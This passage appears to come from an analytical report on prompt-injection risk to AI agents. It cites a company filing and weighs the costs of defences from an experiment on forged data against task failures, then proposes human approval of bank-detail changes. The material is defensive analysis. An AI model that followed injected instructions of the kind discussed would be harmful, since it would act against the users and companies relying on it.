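Agents can do more damage than a model that only outputs a label, and companies have begun to acknowledge this risk to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes a company's quarterly filing from April 2026, which lists prompt injection among the risks to the company and to people who use AI agents. The filing shows that the company considers itself exposed, but it isn't evidence that anyone has attacked it.

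The experiments by Choi and colleagues on forged data give some idea of an agent's trade-off between stopping attacks and completing tasks. Their strongest defence stopped every attack but lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 50 percentage points. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains such an attack and about half of the attacks succeed without the defence, as in the experiment. Over 2,000 tasks, the defence would prevent about one successful attack and cause about 1,000 extra failures, so it is worth using only if a successful attack does more harm than 1,000 failed tasks. Their weaker defence, random tags, would cause about 160 extra failures for each successful attack it prevented.

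An agent that pays large invoices could easily meet even the higher figure, but one that sorts newsletters almost certainly wouldn't. The company could also require a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details. This makes a successful attack less likely to cost anything, without changing the model. Raff and colleagues recommend this kind of solution.
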